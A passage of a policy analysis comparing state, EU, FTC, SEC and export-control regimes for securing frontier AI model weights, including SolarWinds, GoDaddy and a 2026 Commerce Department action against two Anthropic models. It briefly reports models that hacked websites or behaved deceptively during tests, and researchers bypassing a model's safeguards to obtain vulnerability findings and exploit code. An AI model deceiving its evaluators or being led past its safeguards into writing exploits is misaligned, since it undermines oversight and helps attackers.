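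The act entitles the auditor to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything the developer published with redactions. The act doesn't mention access to machines or buildings, or permission to attack them. An auditor could therefore complete the audit by reading documents and talking to staff. The auditor might confirm that a developer's approval rule exists on paper and in the access logs without discovering that an intruder could get around it.

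In a signed report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", identify any material deviations, assess internal controls and describe the audit methods. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If either asks for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. The act exempts "any unredacted version" in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, but the act gives officials no clear right to it.

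This is a serious weakness for security in particular. The developer may redact anything necessary to protect its cybersecurity, and a finding that its defences are poor fits that description better than almost any other. Illinois grants confidentiality in exchange for access, as is usual, but the developer can still keep the detailed results from the officials who could act on them. Those officials would still see the auditor's overall conclusion and a description of what the developer had removed, which might be enough to justify a lawsuit.

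### What the European Code asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to reduce the risks their models pose and to protect the models adequately against cyberattack. The usual threshold is 10²⁵ operations used in training, a tenth of California's. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, which CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary guide to complying with the law. Developers that don't sign it must still comply with the act, but they can show compliance in other ways.

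Signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter must give each covered model an adequate level of protection throughout its life, until they publish its weights or securely delete them. This avoids California's uncertainty about "unreleased" weights. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief could download the more capable model for free.

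The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) starts by requiring each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the signatory should expect. The goal must take account of the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models. OpenAI's framework would not meet this requirement by itself, because it names no attackers for its "High" standard.

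The Code doesn't set the goal or specify how skilled the insiders must be. A developer could write that it aims to stop ordinary employees but not those who can request access to weights. That would satisfy a literal reading of the requirement, and officials would then have to argue that the protection was inadequate for that kind of model.

An appendix lists the controls that signatories should use to meet the goal. They include:

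- a register of every device and location where weights are stored
- encryption of stored weights and of weights in transit
- a review at least every six months of who and what can access the weights
- limits on how fast data can leave through software that has access to the weights
- background checks on staff who could reach the weights
- restricted physical access to data centres, with regular inspections

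A developer may replace a listed control if the alternative achieves the same objective, and may phase the controls in as its models become more capable. Several controls do not specify a number. For example, the Code directs developers to limit how many people have relatively direct access to the weights, while RAND's SL3 benchmark limits the number who can copy them to 20.

The final Code requires a signatory to meet its own Security Goal, supported by the appendix, and the Commission can judge whether the result is adequate. The Code mentions RAND's report as an example of guidance against which a developer can compare its defences, but it doesn't require SL3 or any other RAND level. This gives up a fixed minimum that outsiders would recognise, but avoids writing into European law a scale that RAND never intended as a compliance regime.

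### What reaches the AI Office

A developer gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. On security, the report must state the goal, list every control the developer has implemented, explain how those controls meet the goal, and justify any substitute controls. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires. The report can arrive up to 15 working days late if the office has an interim version and believes the developer is acting in good faith. For its most capable models, the developer must normally send an update at least every six months.

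This is much more than any American state will receive. An official who reads the report can see that a particular control is missing and ask why, which an official in Sacramento may be unable to do. If a summary is needed to assess or reduce the risk, the public gets one that leaves out details that would help an attacker.

The Code calls for regular outside security reviews where the developer's internal expertise is inadequate, but the developer decides whether it is. The Code is stricter about tests of a model's dangerous abilities. Signatories must generally find outside evaluators for these unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or nobody qualified is available. If an outside firm has reviewed a developer's security, the developer must include the available report, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, so it might be able to use such an agreement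 to withhold an embarrassing review.

The Code is also better than the state laws at revealing thefts. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the removal of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. The duty applies even if the signatory only reasonably suspects a breach and nobody has been hurt. Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's sales and administrative systems would probably not have to be reported, because the breach must involve the developer's model.

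The AI Act gives the Commission the power to act on all this. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's enforcement actions, and gives 2 August 2026 as their starting date, a year after the duties began. On that timetable, the AI Office has had these powers for four months. In the terms used here, a request for information is a demand and a recall is a restriction. The Code has no equivalent of a licence, because a developer doesn't have to wait for approval after submitting its Model Report.

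Signatories also promise that if they judge a model's risks unacceptable, including the risk of theft, they will hold the model back, limit its availability or withdraw it until the risks are acceptable. Each developer defines "acceptable" in its own framework but has to justify the definition to the AI Office.

### One filing under each law

Suppose a large developer's framework contains one sentence about security: "Our controls for unreleased model weights are aligned with SL3." The company has implemented most of the measures on RAND's SL3 list, but 35 people can copy the weights, and no outside team has tried to steal them in a test.

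California doesn't require anyone to send this sentence to the state, so an official would have to find it on the company's website. The attorney general could do little with it until an employee reported the 35 people. The attorney general could then argue that a single sentence doesn't describe the company's security practices, that it is misleading, or that the company has broken its own framework. The words "aligned with" weaken the second and third arguments, because the company can reply that it has most of the measures, never promised all of them, and believed the description was fair. The first argument is better, but winning it would produce a penalty of at most $1 million and perhaps a longer description, and the 35 people could keep their access.

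New York's attorney general would have a stronger case from January 2027, because the state will then require a detailed account, and one sentence plainly isn't one. The new office could also write a rule requiring every large developer to state which RAND measures it has and how many people can copy its weights. Developers' claims would then be specific enough for a single fact to disprove. A rule capping the number of people with that access at 20 would be harder to defend in court, because the office's powers exist to implement a disclosure law.

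In Illinois, an auditor would examine the same sentence in 2028 and would probably find the 35 people in access records. The auditor would then have to decide whether a company that exceeds one limit has "substantially complied" with a promise to be "aligned", and reasonable auditors could disagree. If the auditor reported a material deviation, the company could redact the number before the state received the report. The attorney general would know that something was wrong with the company's weight security and could sue to learn more.

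The sentence would be inadequate in Europe even if it were true, because it includes no attackers, no controls and no explanation of how the controls meet a goal. The AI Office could send it back and ask for all three. Since SL3 is meant to stop insiders, the office could also ask how the company reconciles that with so many people having access. If the answers were poor, the office could ask for evidence and might eventually consider a recall. But a recall would be hard to justify on these facts, because the Code sets no limit of 20 people and a developer with 35 carefully vetted people might be adequately protected. The office would have a much stronger case if a red-team exercise had shown that one of them could take the weights unnoticed.

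If the developer had instead written "no more than 20 people can copy our weights", the statement would be false under all three states' laws, because 35 people can, and the company would be in breach of its own framework. The state laws penalise a developer for breaking a specific promise but do little about a vague one, so a cautious lawyer would recommend being vague. New York's demand for detail and the EU's Security Goal both discourage vagueness, but California's wording does very little to discourage it.

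This matters more because METR (2025) and others expect companies to write one document that serves both the European Code and SB 53. METR drafted a model framework that marks which passages derive from each. If a developer publishes its European security goal in such a document, California's attorney general can hold the company to it. The developer can avoid this by giving the details only to the AI Office and publishing a vaguer summary.

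### Whether the penalties are large enough

A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company these laws cover, and far less for the largest. A realistic SL3 red-team exercise could also cost about $1 million, so a company that skipped the exercise and later paid the maximum fine for one false claim would roughly break even.

In the first section's example, a fine had to reach about $59 million to make a false claim unprofitable, even if every claimant was audited. To reach that amount with maximum fines, California would have to prove 59 separate violations, and New York or Illinois would have to prove 21. The acts don't explain how to count violations, so a court might treat a claim that a company repeated in many documents as one violation or as many.

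Besides leading to fines, a lawsuit would expose internal records, worry customers and attract other regulators' attention, and the company's executives might care more about those consequences than about the money. Even so, these penalties would do little to persuade a developer to admit weak security if it expects the admission to lose it a large contract.

### Should officials choose the level?

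The argument for disclosure without fixed standards is that developers know the most about their models' risks, and legislators can't regulate well until they know about them too. The working group that Newsom set up after his veto reasoned this way, and compared the situation to the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about cancer. Legislators also found that companies were already publishing frameworks, but that some gave too little information. On this view, the sensible first step is to require all companies to report and to punish those that lie.

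The argument is stronger for security, because a list of compulsory controls goes out of date as attackers improve and may lead companies to neglect weaknesses that aren't on it. A legislature that had written SL4 into law in 2025 would have had to take a side in a debate that RAND's experts hadn't settled.

Critics reply that an authority can't protect the public by enforcing a standard that the developer chose. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that federal agencies should be able to set formal standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them. It cites the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable risks. New York amended the act a few months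 later and removed both requirements.

The critics are right about the cases that matter most. A company with poor security can comply with SB 53 by describing that security accurately, and the attorney general then has no violation to prosecute. Anthropic's policy shows a subtler form of the problem, because it recommends SL4 for the industry but sets more modest plans for Anthropic itself. A state could punish Anthropic for breaking those plans, but not for falling short of SL4.

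A state can still enforce a security level that a developer chooses for itself. A large developer must follow its framework while it is in force, and the state can penalise a breach of any promise in it that is specific enough. But the developer can choose a low level at the start, and can lower it later by publishing a justification. Either of these makes a framework a poor basis for a licence unless the licence sets its own minimum.

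Legislators could also specify what a security claim must include without setting a minimum level of security. They could require each developer to state which attackers it expects to stop, where it keeps its model weights, the date of the claim, and any outside test of its defences. The EU already requires some of this. Such a rule would cost careful companies little and would let officials compare developers for the first time. Legislators could set a minimum later. SL2 would be the least disputed choice, but it would change little because most frontier developers are probably already at or near that level. An SL3 minimum would change more, but a legislature that adopted it would have to settle the remaining disputes about what SL3 requires.

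California has not assigned anyone to decide when that time has come. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the act's definitions of the models and companies covered, but it need not recommend changes to what they must disclose about security. New York's office has a wider task, because its annual reports, which begin in 2028, must include any changes it recommends to any part of that state's act. By then the office will have read a year of incident reports and, if it asks for them, every large developer's framework.

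## Security statements as grounds for investigation

A government can act on a false security claim even if no law sets a security standard. Officials compare what the company told people with what it was doing and ask whether the difference would have mattered to those people. They don't have to decide how secure the company should have been. Two federal agencies were already bringing such cases against other technology companies before California, New York and Illinois passed penalties for false statements by AI developers.

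The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts for consumers. Under its founding act, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices, and the agency doesn't have to prove that the company knew the statement was false. A sincere mistake about security can therefore break consumer law even where the state AI laws would excuse it as reasonable. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which acts for investors, must prove knowledge or recklessness for its most serious fraud charges.

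### What SolarWinds wrote and what its staff knew

In late 2017 SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells software for managing computer networks, put a "Security Statement" on its website. The company wrote that it followed the cybersecurity framework of NIST, the US standards agency, used a secure process to build its software and monitored its networks. It also wrote that it enforced complex passwords and gave staff access only to the data they needed. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russia later hid malicious code in updates to one of its products, and the attack became public in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown.

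The SEC's case rested largely on the company's own documents. In 2018 an engineer warned that the remote access set-up was "not very secure" and that an intruder could do almost anything before the company noticed. Brown's presentations described critical assets as very vulnerable in 2018, and access to critical systems as "inappropriate" in 2019. The SEC also alleged that SolarWinds routinely gave employees administrator rights they didn't need, and that a server password exposed on a public website was "solarwinds123". That password contained letters and numbers, as the Security Statement promised, but probably didn't meet its promise of complexity.

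### Which words could be false

On 18 July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case and let the rest go forward. At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation.

| What the SEC challenged | Ruling | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Security Statement, on access controls and passwords | Kept | It described particular practices that the internal evidence contradicted |
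| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts praising the company's security | Dismissed | Too general for a reasonable investor to rely on |
| Warnings about cyber risk in investor filings | Dismissed | They described the danger plainly enough |
| The first investor filing about the attack | Dismissed | A fair account, given what the company knew at the time |
| Internal accounting controls | Dismissed | The law covers financial accounting, not cybersecurity |
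| Procedures for telling executives about incidents | Dismissed | Mistakes in using a system don't prove that the system was defective |

Lawyers call the kind of praise in the second row puffery. If a company announces that it puts security first, a court will usually treat that as advertising that nobody takes literally. The statements that survived described what the company was doing at the time, so an engineer's slide could contradict them. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC's Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds* advises the law firm's clients that detailed public statements about security must be accurate and current.

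SolarWinds argued that it wrote the Security Statement for customers, not investors. The judge replied that anyone could read the website, including investors. The same reasoning would probably apply to frontier frameworks, which developers also publish openly.

Anthropic's claim that a second employee must approve access to model weights could be grounds for investigation, because it describes a current practice that access records could contradict. Anthropic also disclosed that some of its ten controls have redacted caveats, which makes the list less likely to mislead. xAI's claim that its security would stop a motivated non-state thief is harder to classify, because it is partly a prediction. But a prediction can mislead if the speaker leaves out that it has little basis, so a regulator could ask whether xAI had ever tested its defences. Google DeepMind's recommendations to the industry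 are the least likely of the three to justify an investigation, since they don't describe its own security.

The judge didn't rule separately on SolarWinds' claim to follow the NIST framework, so it is unclear how a court would treat a developer's claim to be "aligned with" one of RAND's levels.

### A case that ended without an answer

According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025), the two sides told the judge on 2 July 2025, before he had decided whether a trial was necessary, that they had agreed in principle to settle. They never completed the settlement, and on 20 November the SEC permanently dropped the rest of the case. Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), neither side paid the other's costs, and the defendants gave up any claims against the agency.

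The SEC attributed the decision to its own discretion and added, in its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), that the dismissal did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. No court found the Security Statement false, and the company's chief executive maintained that his team had acted with integrity. The 2024 ruling is good evidence that a case based on a specific security statement can survive a motion to dismiss. But it doesn't bind other judges, and the SEC's decision to drop the case is a reason to doubt that it would soon bring a similar one against an AI developer.

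### How GoDaddy's slogans led to 20 years of assessments

The FTC got further with GoDaddy, which hosts websites for about five million customers. The FTC's *GoDaddy Complaint* reproduces years of the company's advertising, including a Facebook advertisement that read "Ridiculously fast. Seriously secure." GoDaddy promised "award-winning security" and a team that watched customers' sites around the clock. It said in its online "Trust Center" that it had built its infrastructure to protect against hackers, malware and phishing.

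According to the FTC's complaint, GoDaddy could monitor only about 15,000 devices as of September 2020, out of roughly 450,000 that it eventually identified. A year earlier, it was running 30,000 servers whose operating systems no longer received security updates, and it had no central way of tracking where they were. Its policy was to keep security logs for at least a year, but it kept some for seven days and others not at all. Until it discovered a breach in March 2020, staff with administrator rights could log in without a second proof of identity. It had also run only one penetration test on each part of its shared hosting service since 2015, and those tests missed weaknesses that the FTC later listed. Intruders repeatedly got into customers' websites and data between 2019 and December 2022.

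In the FTC's *GoDaddy Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2025), the agency sets out three charges:

- GoDaddy unfairly failed to take reasonable security measures.
- It deceived customers by representing that it did take them.
- It deceived them about following Privacy Shield, a scheme for protecting personal data sent from Europe to the United States.

The second charge concerns a claim of "reasonable security", but the advertisements that the complaint reproduces don't contain those words. The FTC inferred the claim from the slogans and the more factual statements together. Consumer law may therefore cover vaguer language than the SolarWinds ruling would. But GoDaddy settled, so no judge decided whether "seriously secure" was a promise or a boast.

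The third charge concerned a claim to follow an outside framework, Privacy Shield, and the facts were unusually favourable to the FTC. Joining was voluntary, but members had to certify every year that they complied, and the scheme's text stated that the FTC could enforce that promise. No comparable scheme exists for RAND's levels. If a government created one, developers could choose whether to join, and false claims of membership would be much easier to prosecute. Even so, when the commissioners voted 3–0 in May 2025 to finalise the order, Melissa Holyoak dissented on the Privacy Shield charge, the only one on which they disagreed.

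The order bans GoDaddy from misrepresenting its security and requires a full security programme with measures aimed at its past failures. These measures are detailed. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GoDaddy must, for example, encrypt connections to certain software interfaces, limit the rate of requests and monitor the traffic. An independent professional must assess the programme at the start and then every two years for 20 years. GoDaddy must cooperate with the assessor and report further incidents, and a senior executive must certify compliance every year.

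A self-assessment thus led to an independent assessment and an attestation, even though no legislature had written a standard for web hosts. The order included no fine, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement under this law. It can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company later breaks the order, so the order is the main deterrent.

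### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the investigation on 30 September, when both companies were under scrutiny for security incidents they had not previously disclosed. On 14 October the agency sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the purpose was to look for possible violations of consumer protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

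Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguarding practices, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The information about what the demands cover comes from one unnamed person. Together, these materials would let the FTC compare what a company advertised with what it did, as the agency did with GoDaddy.

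On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but didn't name the companies. Anthropic was pitching its share offering to investors that day. It said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and it had warned in its filing for the offering that it would probably remain a target of disproportionate government scrutiny. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with the agency.

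No public information shows that weight security is among the subjects. "Safeguarding practices" could include it, but the phrase could equally mean the filters that stop a model from helping with crimes. The incidents that drew the government's attention mostly involved models that hacked websites or behaved deceptively during tests, rather than attempts to steal a model.

If the demands cover weights, the FTC could obtain documents that the public can't see, such as the caveats that Anthropic redacted from its August risk report. It would be hard to accuse Anthropic of hiding its weakness against sophisticated insiders, because the company has admitted that it can't stop them. OpenAI's "High" standard doesn't specify which attackers it covers, so investigators would first have to establish what customers understood it to promise.

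Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump recently created. In October the Force announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix them. The companies could argue that the administration is using consumer law to pursue a wider policy. Whatever the motive, the FTC would still have to show that a company misled its customers or treated them unfairly.

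### Whether liability teaches companies to say less

SolarWinds faced two years of litigation over the most informative page it had published about its security, while its blog posts and podcasts had no lasting legal consequences. A lawyer could reasonably advise an AI developer to publish fewer facts about its security and more general praise of it.

That advice would make sense in the following hypothetical case. A developer is 95% sure that no more than 20 people can copy its weights. Publishing that number would bring in $2 million more business than writing "we strictly limit access". If the number is wrong, a regulator has a 50% chance of finding out, and the resulting lawsuit and lost customers would cost $100 million. The expected cost of publishing is 0.05 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $2.5 million. This is more than the $2 million gain, so the developer chooses the vague sentence even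 though the specific one is very probably true.

Suppose an internal check costing $1 million would cut the chance of error to 1%. The expected cost of liability would fall to $500,000, and the developer would gain roughly half a million dollars by checking and then publishing. If the check cost $3 million, the developer would keep to the vague sentence. Liability for false claims can therefore lead developers to make either careful claims or empty ones, depending on the cost of checking.

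Counting the people who can copy the weights is easy. Testing whether a crime syndicate could steal them takes something like the $1 million red-team exercise that RAND's SL3 implies, and doubt remains even if the red team fails. Liability will probably push developers to describe their security measures and stop predicting which attackers they can keep out. Officials would lose the claims that matter most to them, though the remaining claims would be easier to check.

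American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* describes a related fear among industry leaders that the SEC's approach would discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses, since a regulator could later use the documents against them. This could do more harm than vague advertising, because a company whose engineers stop writing down problems is less likely to fix them and leaves less evidence for investigators. The SEC's withdrawal may have eased the fear, but it also removed some of the pressure on companies to make their public claims match their private records.

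### Late, and on behalf of other people

GoDaddy discovered a major breach in March 2020, and the FTC's order became final in May 2025. OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months after the breach was discovered and had released o3 by the time the order became final. On a similar timetable, an order about a frontier model's weights would come when the model was several generations old, long after any thief had copied them.

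The FTC can demand information before any theft occurs, and a doubtful claim about the security of model weights could support such a demand within weeks. Such a claim is a much weaker basis for restricting a company quickly. A court can order the company to stop making a false claim, but the company can comply by deleting it, without making its weights any safer. GoDaddy did have to improve its defences under a settlement, but that settlement also covered an unfairness charge about the security itself.

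The FTC's unfairness charge against GoDaddy would be difficult to repeat for model weights. The FTC has to show that consumers suffered substantial injury, that they couldn't reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. GoDaddy's customers lost confidential data and control of their websites. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the developer's customers might notice no difference, and the people at risk might never have used the product. A deception charge would also be difficult, because the agency would need to show that claims about the security of weights affect which chatbot people choose. Banks and hospitals may well care about such claims, but ordinary subscribers probably think more about the security of their conversations.

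Investors have a more obvious stake, because the weights are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. Share offerings such as Anthropic's make the SEC's powers more relevant. But a developer that accurately told investors its weights were poorly protected would meet its legal duty to them, and the danger to everyone else would remain.

Enforcement can also expose weaknesses that attackers could use. The FTC wrote in its public complaint that GoDaddy still struggled to monitor its hosting service.

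### When silence isn't an option

The usual reply to the argument about silence is that a legal duty to publish prevents companies from staying silent. A large developer that must describe how it secures its model weights can't respond to the SolarWinds case by deleting its security page. Its lawyers may still prefer vague wording, but they have to weigh the risk of a false statement against the risk of an inadequate one. A state-required framework is also a public statement that the FTC or the SEC could compare with the company's internal records.

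The reply is right that a duty to disclose prevents silence, but the SolarWinds ruling suggests that it does less to prevent vagueness than the reply assumes. Securities law required the company to publish risk warnings, and the judge found its general warnings adequate. The SEC found sentences specific enough to challenge in the Security Statement, which the company had written voluntarily. A company can meet a duty to describe its risks or approaches with text too general for its internal documents to contradict.

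A duty to answer specific questions is harder to evade. If New York's new office asked a developer when an outside team last tested whether it could steal the developer's model weights, the developer could not answer with a general assurance.

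## Export controls on weights and models in 2025 and 2026

Unlike most FTC and SEC actions, export controls don't depend on what a company has said. They can also take effect within hours, whereas the order against GoDaddy came five years after the breach. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends sensitive civilian technology abroad or shares it with a foreigner.

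The department has used this power on advanced AI models in two different ways. In January 2025 it wrote detailed security conditions for data centres that store model weights, but the next administration chose not to enforce them. In June 2026 it sent a letter barring foreigners from two Anthropic models, which took effect the same day and gave no specific reason.

### Weights in the AI Diffusion Rule

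The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Much of the rule dealt with advanced chips. It also added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, according to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A summary by the law firm Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), describes this control as a worldwide licence requirement. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes one of the exceptions, which allowed companies to send the weights to organisations based in allied and partner countries, with some restrictions.

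BIS justified the control by citing American intelligence and homeland security assessments that advanced models might help untrained people develop weapons of mass destruction and might support powerful cyberattacks. Both dangers are at least as great if someone steals the weights as if someone exports them. But an export control applies to weights that a company sends abroad or shares with foreigners, so a developer that kept its weights on American machines would mostly not have needed a licence, however badly it protected them.

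The rule affected security through its conditions for data-centre operators. An operator could apply to become a "validated end user", which would let it import large numbers of advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In exchange, it had to accept conditions on its ownership, staff, buildings and networks, and on any controlled weights it held.

### What a data-centre operator had to prove

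BIS set out the conditions in 19 numbered paragraphs. The ones most relevant to weights required an operator to:

- meet NIST 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, at the level of FedRAMP High, plus nine further controls
- place weights and proprietary training techniques in the highest category for confidentiality, integrity and availability
- store weights on devices that no other organisation used
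- limit how fast data could leave through every interface that reached the weights
- vet staff, and refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of certain countries, including China
- run a programme to detect insider threats
- have no windows in the server areas, and use either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response

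Each year an outside assessor had to attest that the operator met the NIST requirements. The assessor needed accreditation from the FedRAMP office and experience certifying at least one cloud provider at FedRAMP High. BIS could see the certification, ask for records going back five years, and audit the records and the buildings. The operator had to tell BIS if it stopped meeting any condition. BIS could then revoke its status, in one country or worldwide, and deny it chips or export licences.

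Of the American regimes considered so far, this one comes closest to passing all four tests. For many of the conditions, an inspector could prove a breach with a single fact, such as the presence of another company's data on the device that holds the weights. An outsider with relevant experience did much of the checking, and BIS could check the rest itself. The results also affected where an operator could keep controlled weights. A site outside the listed allied countries was allowed only if a company based in one of those countries owned or ran it and the site met the security conditions. BIS also required outside certification, which RAND's SL4 benchmark does not.

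The conditions still had weaknesses. The annual attestation covered the NIST controls, but not the separate paragraph on storing weights and limiting data flows. Those measures matter most against model theft, but BIS would have had to rely on the operator's own claims about them unless it sent its own auditors. An applicant could also qualify with "a credible plan" to meet security standards instead of a record of meeting them, so the first approval could rest partly on a self-assessment.

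The limit on data flows was looser than it looks. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, carefully reviewed set of functions. For a hypothetical but plausible model whose weights fill two terabytes, that threshold is about 127 kilobytes a second. An interface just below it could remain general-purpose. RAND assumes a thief would need only a tenth of the data, which would take about 18 days to extract at that speed. BIS could have replied that "extracted" covers the weights in any useful form, but the rule's text didn't include that definition, and an operator would have preferred to read it as extracting all the data.

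The conditions also applied to operators, but attackers are just as likely to reach the weights through a developer's own offices and staff. The rules would not have covered an engineer in San Francisco with permission to copy a model unless the engineer's employer was also a validated end user.

### A rule that nobody enforces

Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but its main security paragraphs were not due until January 2026. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* notes that BIS had not yet published the formal notice needed to change the regulations. BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* were still in the regulations in late August 2026, with every security condition intact.

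The Diffusion Rule is therefore the nearest American precedent for a licence condition on weight security, but it was never enforced. No assessor had to attest to anything under it, so there is no record of how many operators would have failed or whether BIS had the staff to inspect them. A later administration could presumably enforce the rule, or copy its conditions into a new one, faster than it could write a standard from scratch.

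NIST has since drafted guidance that such a standard could use. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the law firm Wiley expects that government contracts may incorporate the draft once it is final. NIST treats security as a duty that operators, their customers and model owners share, but its draft measures focus more on operators, as the Diffusion Rule did.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

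On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. The Commerce Department intervened three days later.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requires a licence for sharing either model with any foreigner. Anthropic turns both off for everyone. |
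| 18 June | Four members of Congress ask Lutnick for the factual and legal basis. |
| 23 June | A customer of Anthropic sues the government. |
| 26 June | Lutnick allows approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the licence requirement for both models. |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide. |

*Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the first letter's central sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality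 in real time, so it shut out Americans as well.

The trigger was a report from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models and also develops its own. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The report reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

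Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the shutdown, objected to the evidence and the procedure. Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic later ran the same tests on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

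The administration, by contrast, says Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release beforehand. If both accounts are accurate, officials changed their minds within three days because of one new report and how the company reacted to it.

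Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. A company on better terms with Washington might have received a phone call instead of a letter. Officials may still have been sincerely concerned about Fable 5, and that month they also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

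### The legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without public rule-making. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The 2018 act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that the technology will be diverted to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

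Mayer Brown thinks Commerce used both grounds in a new way. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or treated remote access as an export. BIS gave the opposite advice about cloud software in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and those opinions are still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked it. The regulation on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

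The government's case was strongest on the facts. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports by Anthropic and others about the models' hacking abilities gave some support to the finding of an unacceptable risk. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts.

No court had settled these questions when the dispute ended. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. Legion argued that the order went beyond the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion sued, so the judge had much less reason to rule on the order.

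### Why the letters changed

In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He allowed the organisations on a list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed restricted for four more days. One possible reason is that Commerce could name everyone who would use Mythos 5, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable 5.

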